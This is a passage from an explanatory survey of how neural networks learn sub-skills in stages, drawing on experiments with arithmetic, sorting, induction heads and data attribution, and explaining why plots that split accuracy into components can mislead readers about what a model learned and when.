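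On this account, the loss plateaus when the network is near the best solution possible with a given number of units. Once another unit has grown large enough to matter, the loss falls quickly until the network approaches the best solution with one more unit, where learning slows again.

This requires the units to grow at different times, and Zhang and colleagues found two reasons why they might. In a linear network, which only adds up weighted inputs, weights grow exponentially at first, at a rate that depends on how strongly a pattern in the inputs correlates with the answers. If the weights for two patterns start at 0.001 and grow at rates of 2 and 1, the slower one is still at 0.03 when the faster one reaches 1. In a simplified form of attention, a head that starts with slightly larger weights grows faster than the others. In the simplest version, a weight *v* grows at the rate *v*². If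 two weights start at 0.002 and 0.001, the smaller one has only reached 0.002 when the larger one reaches 1.

The two mechanisms should produce different plateaus, and simulations confirmed this. In linear networks, extra units have little effect, while making the patterns equally strong removes every plateau except the first. In simplified attention, extra heads shorten the plateaus, and making the patterns equally strong shortens them without removing them. Larger starting weights shorten the plateaus in both. The length of a plateau therefore depends on the network as well as on how hard the next sub-skill is.

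The analysis of training covers only two-layer networks, and doesn't fit all of those. It is also unknown whether every plateau corresponds to the solution of a smaller network. Gopalani and Hu observed partial solutions on plateaus. A model trained to add neighbouring numbers in a list quickly got the first answer right, which required only copying, and stayed poor at the rest. But this model had only one attention head, so its later jump can't have come from starting to use another.

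The theories are compatible, and Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz describe their results as movement from saddle to saddle. The staircase theory concerns which step a network can learn next on a given task, whereas Zhang and colleagues count the network's units. A new unit does not necessarily correspond to a named skill, since it might improve three components at once or only half of one.

### Adding from the top digit down

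In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) tested the order in which transformers learn the sub-skills of arithmetic. They trained models with about 10 million parameters on a million sums of four numbers between 0 and 999, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. People are taught to start with the units, because each column depends on the carry from the column to its right.

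The models learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. To test whether this was because the models write the thousands digit first, the researchers also trained models to write the answer backwards (1740 as 0471), which lets each digit build on the carry from the one just written. The order of learning stayed the same, but training took longer and had more pronounced plateaus.

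The predicted sums were also close to the right ones long before they were exact. The errors roughly followed a normal distribution, centred near zero, that narrowed during training. Plots of the errors extend to 800 on either side of zero for the first 2,000 steps, to 100 around step 10,000 and to 20 just after step 60,000.

The models learned the digits in a different order for multiplication. When they multiplied a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit, accuracy spread down from the highest digits while the units digit improved early. The same happened with 50-digit numbers and when the answer's digits were written in scrambled orders.

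### Why the units digit is hard to find

The proposed cause is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are independent. For four random numbers, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues proved the following:

- The hundreds digit of any one of the numbers gives some information about the thousands digit of the sum.
- No single input digit gives any information about the hundreds, tens or units digit of the sum.
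- An input digit does give information about the sum's digit in the same column if one also knows what that column carries to the next.

The hundreds digit of a single number helps predict the size of the sum. If that digit is 0, the average sum is 1,548, and if it is 9, the average is 2,448. A 7 in the units place of one number doesn't help predict the last digit of the sum, because the other three numbers are equally likely to shift it to any value. Even three of the four units digits don't help without the fourth. A model therefore can't make partial progress on the units digit of the sum, much as it can't on the lone product in the staircase experiments.

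Knowing the carry out of a column changes this. If the units column carries nothing, its digits add up to at most 9, so if one number ends in 9, the sum must too. A model can infer a column's carry from the next column to the left. In the example, the hundreds digits add up to 16 but the sum contains 17 hundreds, so the tens column must have carried 1. A model that predicts the hundreds digit reliably has to estimate that carry, and can reuse the estimate when it learns the tens digit.

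(The units digit of a product is easier. If a number ends in 0, so does any multiple of it, and if it ends in an even digit, the product is even. A single input digit is informative from the start, which fits the early progress at that end.)

As further evidence, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues measured the mutual information between input digits and the model's predictions. It reached the level in the training data at the same moments as the loss dropped. This is fairly weak support, because a model that predicts a digit correctly will almost automatically reproduce the data's mutual information for that digit, however it learned to predict it.

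### Taking a digit away

A better test is to disrupt one digit during training and see which other digits the model gets wrong more often. In most of these experiments, the researchers replaced one digit of each training answer with a random digit. In two others, they left the answers correct but set the loss for one digit to zero, so the model got no feedback on it. When the model guesses a digit, it is wrong about 90% of the time.

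| Digit disrupted | Method | Answer written | Effect on the other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | Random | Backwards | Hundreds, tens and units stay at chance |
| Thousands | Random | Forwards | Hundreds, tens and units stay at chance |
| Thousands | No loss | Backwards | Hundreds, tens and units stay near chance |
| Hundreds | Random | Backwards | Tens error stays above 20%, units not learned |
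| Hundreds | Random | Forwards | Tens and units learned, about five times more slowly |
| Hundreds | No loss | Backwards | Tens and units stay near chance, thousands also poor |
| Tens | Random | Backwards | Units still learned |
| Units | Random | Backwards | Higher digits learned without difficulty |

The thousands digit clearly matters for learning the other digits. Random answers could have harmed learning by adding noise to training, but removing the loss on the thousands digit had the same effect even though the answers were correct. In the backwards format, the model writes the thousands digit last, so a person using the textbook method could learn the other digits just as well without ever being tested on it.

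The model learned the units digit even when the tens digit was random, so the results don't support a strict chain in which each digit needs the one directly above it. The experiment that removed the loss on the hundreds digit is also hard to interpret, because the model did poorly on the thousands digit despite still receiving feedback on it. Removing the loss therefore affected more than the digits below the hundreds.

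### Larger models, written-out working and a contrary result

The top-down order also appeared with other random seeds, with scrambled answer digits and with reversed input numbers. Models with 20 and 100 million parameters learned in the same order, though they needed more steps. Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model that the researchers fine-tuned on the sums, also learned in this order but didn't reach full accuracy in 200,000 steps.

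Other changes made more difference. With two other ways of encoding token positions, models learned the higher digits from the top down but hadn't learned the units digit after 2 million steps. In a variant in which every token can use information from all the text so far, including later tokens, the higher digits again improved first, but the units digit later overtook the tens.

Written-out working had the largest effect. Some models learned to group the digits by column before giving the answer, for example by starting 811 + 856 + 239 + 313 with 100(8 + 8 + 2 + 3). This cut training from about 60,000 steps to 10,000 but didn't change the order in which they learned the digits. Others also wrote down the total of each column, as in 100(21) + 10(10) + 1(19). They needed only 1,000 steps and learned the thousands digit first, then the other three almost simultaneously, so most of the top-down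 order disappeared. Neither format produced the textbook order. In the blog post *shattered compositionality*, Zhong (2026), one of the researchers, concludes that transformers don't learn rules unless they are given carefully designed reasoning data.

Models don't always learn digits from the top down. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two five-digit numbers, and the loss fell much faster on the units digit than on the others. Having fewer addends can't fully explain the difference, because Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues also found the top-down order with two numbers. Gopalani and Hu likewise report that in two-number addition the final carry, which is the top digit, is learned early. But Qiu and colleagues used longer numbers, a shallower model and a different measure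 of progress, and the results don't show which of these matters. For multiplication by a single digit, the two teams agree that the top and units digits are learned first.

The order also depends on how one splits the task. When Qiu and colleagues grouped the digits of the product by the carrying they required, the loss fell first for digits without a carry, then for simple carries, and last for carries that cause further carries. A textbook might well teach them in that order, so the model can look human-like here, even though its learning order can look odd when the digits are grouped by position.

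### When sub-skills compete

Earlier sub-skills can help later ones, as the theories so far describe, but they can also interfere with them. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues trained models to compare two four-digit numbers and answer "greater", "less" or "equal". The two numbers were identical in a fifth of the training examples. The researchers then tested the models on pairs that differ in only one digit, such as 9157 and 1157.

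The models soon learned to compare the thousands digits. At around step 200, their errors rose again on pairs that differed only in that digit, apparently because the models were learning to answer "equal" and the other three digits matched. Later the errors fell and did not rise again. The same pattern appeared with other random seeds. On ordinary test questions, accuracy improved at about the same time at every level of similarity, so the conflict between the two skills was visible only on the targeted pairs.

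To sort four numbers of three or four digits each, a model must apply rules in order, comparing the lengths first, then the first digits if the lengths are equal, and so on. The models first learned to write numbers of the right length, then learned to compare the digits largely in parallel, with the fourth digit somewhat later. Meanwhile, they applied the rules in the wrong order. Given 2774, 524, 996 and 875, they often started the list with a 2, as if the first digit mattered more than the length. This error peaked at 78% around step 150 and then declined.

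When every number had four digits, so that length didn't matter, the model reached 80% on first-digit comparison in 130 steps, compared with 310 when lengths were mixed. The researchers attribute the difference to competition, but practice could also explain it, because the test used only four-digit numbers and just one in 16 of the mixed-length training examples consisted entirely of those.

Some errors survived until the end of training. The models sometimes combined pieces of two numbers, for instance turning 6589 and 6682 into 6582 and 6689. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues compared lists in which two digit cues conflict with lists in which they agree:

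| Two middle numbers | Hundreds digits | Units digits | Mixing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6589 and 6682 | First is smaller | First is larger | 6.63% |
| 6582 and 6689 | First is smaller | First is smaller | 3.61% |

The rates are averages over the last ten checkpoints, with standard deviations of about half a percentage point. The gap is much larger than that, but the standard deviations don't show how much the gap would differ in another run.

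Conflicting cues only partly explain the mixing errors, which disappeared when the two numbers had different tens digits, as in 6589 and 6672, even though the cues still conflicted. The models may fail to track which number they are copying when both have the same digit in the same place, and conflicting cues then make a wrong continuation more likely.

The researchers use the term "shattered compositionality" for sub-skills that a model learns in reverse order or in parallel, especially if they keep interfering with one another. They suspect that larger language models have the same weakness. Ten open models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters, became less accurate on word problems as the researchers lengthened the sums by up to six quantities. Some answers left out a term or counted one twice. But accuracy would also fall if each step had a fixed chance of error and no sub-skills competed,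 because longer sums have more steps.

### A component need not be a step the model takes

One could factorise a model's accuracy on addition by following the textbook procedure. The first factor would be the probability that the units digit is right, the second would be the probability that the tens digit is right given that the units digit is, and so on. These factors would multiply to the accuracy even if the model never handled columns separately.

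Suppose a model only estimates the size of the sum, with normally distributed errors around the right answer. As the estimates become more precise, the share of wrong digits would change as follows:

| Standard deviation of the error | Thousands wrong | Hundreds wrong | Tens wrong | Units wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 63% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 8% | 63% | 90% |
| 1 | 0.08% | 0.8% | 8% | 62% |

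Only the precision of a single estimate changes during training, but this makes the model appear to learn the digits in order, from most to least significant. Someone who interpreted the curves as stages would wrongly attribute four sub-skills to the model.

The trained transformers' errors resemble those of an estimator, although a smoothly improving estimate alone wouldn't produce their plateaus. Four-number models with over 97% accuracy on ordinary sums scored 95.3% on sums within 2 of a multiple of 1,000, where a small miss can change every digit, as when a model answers 1998 instead of 2001. (Such sums can also involve awkward carries.) Nested conditions such as "within 500", "within 50", "within 5" and "exactly right" might therefore describe these models better than digits do.

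Division is an even clearer example, because the units digit of the answer comes last in long division and depends on every remainder before it. When a one-layer model from Qiu and colleagues divided eight-digit numbers by multi-digit ones, it got only 1.2% of the answers entirely right. Its accuracy was 10.5% on the tens digit, which is about chance, but 90.5% on the units digit. The last digits of the two numbers limit what the answer can end in, so the model could find the units digit without doing the earlier steps. For example, if a number ending in 4 divides exactly by 6, the answer must end in 4 or 9.

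Sometimes a component matches something in the network. Kangaslahti and colleagues' clustering separated carries from other digits, although it was given no information about carries. In *Assign and Add*, small transformers had to add numbers that were given either directly or as variables. They used the same internal module for the addition in both cases, so the addition component was a real step in their computation. The models learned to add before they learned to handle variables, even though a person would have to look up a variable before adding it.

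## Testing whether a component caused a jump

A component may match a real step in the network's computation without causing a jump. Splitting a score shows, by arithmetic alone, that accuracy would have been lower if a factor had kept its old value. It takes an experiment to show that learning the property behind the factor made the model improve, so that the jump would not have happened in a run where the model couldn't learn that property.

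### True arithmetic, wrong cause

Take the city model again, at the checkpoint where its accuracy is 10%. Suppose it now learns to read road signs, a third of the photographs show a legible one, and it answers the rest as before. Accuracy rises to 40%, and the factors change as follows:

| | Continent factor | Country factor | City factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
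| After | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

If the city factor had stayed at 0.25, accuracy would have reached only 15%. On the logarithmic scale, the city factor accounts for 71% of the rise. Both statements are correct, but the model has learned to read signs, not to tell apart the cities within a country. When it gets the city right, it also gets the country and continent right, so blurring the signs would undo all three gains.

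The arithmetical claim also describes a model that may be impossible. If a model reads signs, its city factor can't stay at 0.25 while its other factors rise, so no training run would produce the 15%.

The three factors rise together here because they share a cause. Two abilities can also improve at the same time because one depends on the other, or because both happen to take about the same number of steps. The curves look alike in all these cases. Researchers use four kinds of test to distinguish them, listed here from weakest to strongest:

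| Test | What a positive result shows | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Find the component inside the network before the jump | The information was present by then | The network may not use it |
| Remove it from the trained network | The finished network needs it | The removal may disturb other things, and it says little about how learning went |
| Suppress or supply it during training | The jump, or at least its timing, depends on it | The change may affect other things the model learns |
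| Retrain on altered data | The skill depends on those data | The same data may teach several things |

A causal claim about a jump requires comparing one training history with another, and the last two tests both do this. Altering the data is the less artificial of the two because the network and the loss function stay the same, but it measures the effect of the data and so gives only indirect evidence about the component.

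### Intermediate results on the plateau

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on ten tasks with well-understood solution methods. The tasks included binary addition and multiplication, and breadth-first search, which visits the points of a network in order of their distance from a starting point. They did 18,544 training runs with widely varying amounts of computation. No run repeated a training example, so the models couldn't improve by memorising. On six of the tasks, the lowest loss for a given amount of computation stayed level or fell slowly, then dropped steeply as computation increased. Loss also dropped abruptly within single runs.

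The researchers used probes to find out what the models had learned before the drop. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one fact, such as whether a column carries a 1, from the numbers inside a network. They trained each probe on 10,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 others. They also trained probes on networks with random weights, because even an untrained network passes on some information about its input.

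Probes could read several intermediate results while the task loss had hardly changed, including carries in addition and multiplication and the queue of nodes waiting to be visited in breadth-first search. Naidu and colleagues call these results quiet features. The models usually learned them first for early positions in the sequence, but in breadth-first search they learned them first for later positions. Probes could read other intermediate results only during or after the drop in loss.

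The early appearance of a quiet feature doesn't show that it causes the drop. The order in which features appear is also a poor guide to their dependencies. In the longer 2025 version of the paper, Naidu and colleagues report that some features emerged at the same time even though one depends on the other in the standard algorithm.

For many quiet features, the probes became less accurate again in runs with more computation than the drop required, although they still did better than probes on random networks. The models may have represented the same results in another way. A researcher who examined only the best-trained model could therefore underestimate how clearly a feature had been present earlier.

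Gopalani and Hu trained a small model to add neighbouring numbers and found other changes during its plateau. Within about 50 steps, the model was repeating itself, with about 80% of its output tokens identical to the token that followed. Its internal states for different answers also became nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means the same direction). Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but the repetition declined, the states grew less alike, and attention shifted towards the numbers needed for each answer.

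The early collapse also occurs in larger models. In four Pythia language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to over 0.9 within a few training steps. But repetition, similarity and attention all changed before the loss did, so their timing can't show which of them, if any, was limiting the model's learning.

### Removing a component from the trained model

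Naidu and colleagues went on to remove quiet features from trained models. A probe for a yes-or-no feature computes a score *w* · *x* + *b* from the network's internal state *x*, and a score of zero means that it considers both answers equally likely. They replaced *x* with the nearest state that has a score of zero:

*x* − [(*w* · *x* + *b*)/‖*w*‖²] *w*

This erases what the probe could read and changes the state as little as possible. For comparison, they did the same with random directions. The table shows how much more accuracy the models lost when they removed the feature:

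| Task | Feature removed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | −41.2 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Carry | −50.4 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | −75.1 |
| Addition, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | 0.0 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Next bit of the first number | −92.7 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Next bit of the first number | −6.4 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | −20.3 |
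| Multiplication, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | −0.05 |
| Maximum subarray, 64 numbers | Whether the previous number is negative | −4.1 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Queue | −43.6 |

(The maximum-subarray task is to find the stretch of a list with the largest sum.)

A successful probe is weak evidence that a model uses the information the probe finds. In 16-bit addition, for example, removing the next bit of the first number made no difference, so either the model didn't use that bit or it had another copy that the probe missed. The carry results are much more consistent and are good evidence that the trained models use carries.

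Naidu and colleagues go further and conclude that the features are causally related to the eventual drop in loss. Ablating a finished model can't establish that, because the model has already learned the task. The early carries were readable by probes before the drop, which suggests that they were not the last missing piece. Naidu and colleagues explain that the loss can't fall far until all the necessary pieces are in place. The early carries would then be like a factor that has already risen, and the jump would come from something else, perhaps the carries at later positions.

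Removing parts of a trained network has a further problem. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) point out that a structure can develop early in training and then lose its function, like the human tailbone. By then, other parts of the network may be so entangled with it that removing it still does damage. They argue that researchers have to intervene while the model is learning.

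### Intervening during training

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues applied this to BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. In each of three runs, the loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. As the drop began, some attention heads abruptly started to focus on grammatically related words. In "builds ugly nests", for example, "nests" is related to both "builds" and "ugly". Soon afterwards, the models became much better at scoring grammatical sentences above ungrammatical ones. Continuous measures showed the same transitions, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain them.

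This sequence suggested that grammatical attention made the grammatical ability possible. However, runs with more grammatical attention did not tend to perform better. To test its role, the researchers added a term to the loss, equal to a constant λ times the attention between grammatically related words. A positive λ penalises this attention, and a negative λ rewards it. These were the averages after 100,000 steps:

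| Training | Loss | Language understanding | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Attention rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 59% | 74% |
| Attention penalised throughout | 2.02 | 69% | 67% |
| Attention penalised for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 74% | 75% |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, the models showed no clear jump in either grammatical attention or grammatical ability. This is much better evidence than the timing was that the attention plays a causal role. But the models still scored 67% on grammar, where guessing between two sentences would give 50%, so they could learn some grammar in other ways. Rewarding the attention didn't improve the grammar score, and the loss ended up much worse.

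Penalised models differed from ordinary ones in more than their lack of grammatical attention. Their loss had an earlier drop, at about step 6,000, which Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues attribute to the models learning a competing strategy. A brief early penalty slightly improved the loss, though the benefit faded with longer training. Lifting the penalty during the early drop produced the worst models. When it was lifted only after a long time, the jump in grammatical attention never came.

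Gopalani and Hu changed the attention in their model directly. Multiplying the attention on the useful positions by ten from the start of training shortened the plateau, while multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it. They also started new models with some parts already in their final state and trained the rest from scratch. The plateau disappeared when they started with the final attention pattern, but it remained when they started with the final embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens) or the final feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately.

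The comparison with other parts makes this convincing because it shows that supplying a finished part isn't always enough to remove the plateau. It remains unclear why the attention pattern takes so long to learn.

One can also test whether a suspected mechanism is sufficient. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studies induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. It uses 19 quantities to describe a small model, three of which together form an induction head. When only these three could change during training, the induction head emerged in much the same way and slightly sooner. The other 16 therefore did not need to change for the loss to drop.

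### Separating two abilities that emerge together

Induction heads are also central to a dispute about two abilities that appear at about the same time. They form abruptly in language models, and as they do, the loss drops sharply and the models get better at in-context learning, which means learning from examples in the prompt. Some researchers concluded that induction heads were responsible for in-context learning in general.

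Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a billion-parameter model while ignoring its loss on every token that it could have predicted by copying from earlier in the text, about 32% of all tokens. For a control model, they ignored the loss on the same number of tokens chosen at random. At step 5,000, a normally trained model could continue a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, the control model 93.5%, and the model with no loss on copyable tokens 13.3%. The control shows that learning from fewer tokens was not enough to cause the poor copying.

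They then tested the ordinary model and the model without the incentive on 34 tasks that require more than copying. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the right answer is "Cairo". At the end of training, the ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the other model 19.5%. When none of the examples in the prompt contained the right answer, the ordinary model averaged 15.1% and the other 22.1%. Both models acquired the ability to do these tasks at about the same time, although the model without the incentive never went through the abrupt change in copying.

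This makes it unlikely that the abrupt change is a precondition for the other ability. However, the experiment did not eliminate copying entirely, and the scores were low in absolute terms. The main comparison used one random seed, and the control run stopped at step 5,000.

### Retraining on altered data

Changing the training data tests what a model has to see to learn a skill. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues did this by randomising one digit of every training answer. In ordinary text, it is harder to know which parts to change, so researchers first estimate how much each piece of text contributes to the skill.

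In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated which training texts contribute most to induction heads in models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They then removed the top texts, at most 10% of the total, and retrained the models. The induction heads formed later, whereas removing the same number of random texts had almost no effect. Repeating the top texts made the heads form sooner. Many of these texts were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML code.

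The models eventually reached similar induction scores with or without these texts, so the texts affected when the jump happened much more than whether it happened. This distinction applies to the other interventions too. If removing data only delays a jump, a researcher who stops training too soon will wrongly conclude that the data were necessary.

Chen, Luo and Pan also found that in-context learning improved or worsened along with the induction heads, which they regard as evidence of a causal link. This seems to conflict with the results of Şahin and colleagues, but repetitive text might train both abilities directly. The measure of in-context learning also matters. A common one is how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. Şahin and colleagues found that the sudden rise in this measure during ordinary training disappears when neither token can be predicted by copying,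 so the rise mainly reflects copying.

The effect of a training example can also change during a run. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to link animals and plants with their features. It learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds. Examples of dogs helped it learn about sparrows in the earlier stage, because both are animals, but hurt in the later one. The researchers confirmed this by retraining without the dog examples. They also removed single examples for short periods, and the effect was largest when the example's estimated influence was at its peak. A single score for the whole run could hide these changes, because the helpful and harmful effects may cancel out.

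### Scoring data while a skill forms

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such scores remain while a model acquires a skill. They trained models with 86 and 152 million parameters from scratch on equal parts web text and arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts such as "88 * 2 = 176", explanations in words, and short pieces of code. The training data contained problems with two operations, but never an addition followed by a multiplication. The test had 200 problems of this kind, and the larger model solved all of them after a third of its training.

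Their scoring method, MAGIC, works backwards through every training step in a given period. For each block of 512 tokens, it calculates how the loss on the test problems would change if the block counted slightly more or less. Adding up the scores of several blocks predicts the effect of removing them. To check the predictions, the researchers removed a random 1% of the blocks, retrained from the same checkpoint, and repeated this 48 times for each period. They measured agreement by the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for chance. For the larger model, they examined four periods of 100 steps:

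| Period | Problems solved at the start | Loss at the end | Median agreement | Range over eight problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 of 200 | 0.342 | 0.99 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Skill appearing | 17 of 200 | 0.101 | 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.96 |
| Skill forming | 89 of 200 | 0.0067 | 0.99 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Skill present | 174 of 200 | 0.00055 | 0.99 | 0.99 to 0.99 |

The scores were thus least reliable just as the skill appeared, but they still predicted the effects of retraining well. A much simpler method, which compares gradients at a single checkpoint, reached only 0.21 and 0.13 in the two periods of the larger model's training where the researchers tried it. It rated arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful, which sounds plausible, so the researchers could tell that its scores were poor only by retraining.

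MAGIC failed over long periods. For a full run of the smaller model, 44.7% of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. A version that limited the scores' growth reached agreement of only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs, which is close to chance. With 256 blocks per step, agreement was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps but −0.08 over 400. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) also identifies the length of the period and the learning rate as main sources of error in methods of this type.

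The scores also apply to just one run. Rankings of the same blocks under different seeds, batch sizes or training methods had correlations of at most 0.09. Results for whole formats were more stable. Worked examples and isolated facts were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, so a high share of helpful blocks doesn't mean that a format is helpful overall.

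MAGIC predicts changes in loss rather than accuracy. Within the scored periods that the researchers checked, accuracy rose by a few problems at most, and the main jump came later. Even an agreement of 0.99 therefore doesn't show which data caused the jump in accuracy.

To test that more directly, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues deleted whole formats. They started from the checkpoint at which the model solved 17 problems, removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks, and trained on the rest for eight epochs, with three runs for each deletion:

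| Deleted blocks | Problems solved, of 200 | Share of arithmetic in the remaining data |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 148 | 50% |
| Worked examples | 0 | 43% |
| Isolated facts | 126 | 43% |
| Code | 139 | 43% |
| Explanations in words | 144 | 43% |
| Web text | 163 | 57% |

The gain from deleting web text may just reflect the larger share of arithmetic in the remaining data. For the same reason, random deletion isn't an ideal comparison for the four arithmetic formats. Among these formats, though, deleting isolated facts led to 13 to 18 fewer solved problems than deleting code or explanations.

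Deleting worked examples had by far the largest effect, and the model could no longer solve even the 17 problems it could solve at the start. But worked examples were also the only format that matched the test, in which the model has to write out its steps after a marker. The models depended heavily on format. Those trained on arithmetic scored up to 99% in some formats, but no more than 2% when the same problems were in ordinary English. Without worked examples, the model might have become unable to combine two operations, or it might just have stopped writing its answers in the required form. Measuring how often each retrained model writes an answer in a usable form, and how often those usable answers are correct, would help to distinguish these explanations.

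## How stages are over-read

Few published factorisations come with experiments like these, so readers usually have only the curves as evidence. A chart in which one component rises after another can mislead them even if every number is correct, because it looks like a record of what the model learned and when.

### A chain that means nothing

Saha and colleagues split accuracy on Alchemy into three factors: whether the model names a stone from the puzzle, whether that stone is in a smaller set that contains the answer, and whether it is the right stone. They point out that the three multiply to give the accuracy curve. This is a useful check on the counting, but any nested chain passes it, so it isn't evidence that the factors measure something the model learned.

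Take the invented run on two-digit sums, and paint the hundred possible answers at random in five colours, twenty of each. The first condition is that the model's answer has the same colour as the right answer, and the second is that it is the right answer. These conditions are nested, because the right answer always has the right colour. Suppose a wrong answer has the right colour only by luck, which happens 19 times in 99. On average, the factors are then:

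| Steps | 0 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1% | 10% | 11% | 52% | 97% |
| Right colour | 20% | 27% | 28% | 61% | 98% |
| Right answer, given right colour | 5% | 37% | 39% | 85% | 99% |

The model has never received any information about the colours, yet both factors start at their chance levels and end near 100%. On the plateau, the second factor is at seven times its chance level while the first has barely moved, as if the model had learned to tell apart answers of the same colour before it learned the colours. On the logarithmic scale, colour's share of the jump between steps 5,000 and 7,000 is 57%.

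The accuracy alone produces these curves. If accuracy is *a*, and a share *e* of the wrong answers meet a condition, then the share of all answers that meet it is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*e*

A component's score rises with accuracy even if *e*, the share of wrong answers that get the component right, stays the same. Only *e* can therefore add information beyond the accuracy. For the colours, *e* is 19% throughout. For the last digit, *e* is 100% on the plateau, although only 9 of the 99 possible wrong answers end in the right digit. The first Alchemy factor also adds information. The model chooses among 108 stones, eight of which belong to the puzzle. When its accuracy was stuck at 12.5%, all its wrong answers were stones from the puzzle, compared with about 7% for random wrong answers.

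A researcher can report *e* for each condition, next to its value for random groups of the same size. A high *e* shows that the errors have a pattern, but not that the model has a separate ability. The model that only estimates the size of a sum would also get the thousands digit right in most of its wrong answers.

### Two chains, two stories

Even sensible conditions can give conflicting orders of learning. In the Alchemy task with the withheld potions, the right answer is always in the half of the cube without the starting stone. Saha and colleagues used the chain "in the puzzle, in the correct half, exact stone". The in-puzzle factor rose between about epochs 20 and 100, the exact-stone factor between 100 and 240, and the correct-half factor between 220 and 320. It looks as if the model learned to find the exact stone before it learned which half to search.

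Now replace "in the correct half" with "next to the starting stone". This chain is nested too, because the right answer is always one of the starting stone's three neighbours. The table compares the two chains. Its values are not measurements and don't appear in the paper. They follow from the shape of the cube if the model guesses evenly among the stones in each row:

| Stones the model chooses from | Accuracy | Correct half | Exact stone, given half | Neighbour | Exact stone, given neighbour |
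|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/3 |
| The three neighbours | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| The neighbours and the opposite corner | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Only the right one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the model goes from guessing among all eight stones to guessing among the neighbours, and then to the right answer. In the published chain, the exact-stone factor rises first, while the correct-half factor dips and rises only later. In the other chain, the neighbour factor rises first and the exact-stone factor follows, without any dip. The neighbour factor then accounts for all of the first improvement, from 1/8 to 1/3, but in the published chain the exact-stone factor accounts for 141% of it. Both chains describe the same answers, so the claim that the model found the exact stone first depends on which chain is used.

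In an appendix, Saha and colleagues come close to the second chain. Every stone has a reward of −3, −1, +1 or +15, and a potion moves the reward up or down one level. They tracked how often the model chose a neighbour of the starting stone, and how often it chose any stone whose reward is one level away from the starting stone's. If the starting stone has a reward of −3 or +15, only its three neighbours are one level away. For the other six of the eight stones, which have rewards of −1 or +1, the stone at the opposite corner of the cube is also one level away.

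The table's third row describes a model that relies on rewards alone for those six stones. Its correct-half factor stays at 1/2, so the dip must come from the other two starting stones, or from a model that has also ruled out the opposite corner. The measured curves fit the neighbour-based account. The model chose the two wrong neighbours more often for a while and then stopped choosing them, and the exact-stone factor rose sooner for starting stones with a reward of −3 or +15.

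The same checkpoints can also give either order, depending on what the input includes during testing. When Saha and colleagues hid the starting stone's reward while testing the saved checkpoints, the correct-half factor was consistently higher than the exact-stone factor, and it no longer dipped. The models had trained with the rewards visible, so this doesn't show how a model trained without them would learn.

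Saha and colleagues conclude that the model learns from coarse to fine, first narrowing the options by reward or by half and then finding the exact stone. This is plausible, but hard to refute if the researcher can choose the coarse set after seeing the results, because whatever group the wrong answers fall into can then serve as the coarse set.

One remedy is to publish the counts for kinds of answer that don't overlap, so that readers can compute other chains themselves. Four kinds are enough for both chains here: the right stone, the two wrong neighbours, the other three stones in the correct half, and the other two in the starting stone's half. (Answers from outside the puzzle need a fifth count.)

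Another check is to test a different sequence of stages, as Saha and colleagues did for the task of inferring a single potion's effect from examples with several potions. They tested whether the model first narrowed its answers to six stones: the starting stone's neighbours and the stones that the potion could lead to. The curve for these six rose at almost the same time as the curve for their original condition, which counts only the four stones that the potion could lead to, so there was no sign of an extra stage, though this rules out only the intermediate set they tested.

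### A factor that falls while nothing gets worse

A conditional factor is calculated only on answers that met the previous condition. In the city example, one such factor fell slightly because those answers came to include harder photographs. This effect can be large enough to reverse the conclusion a reader would draw from the factor.

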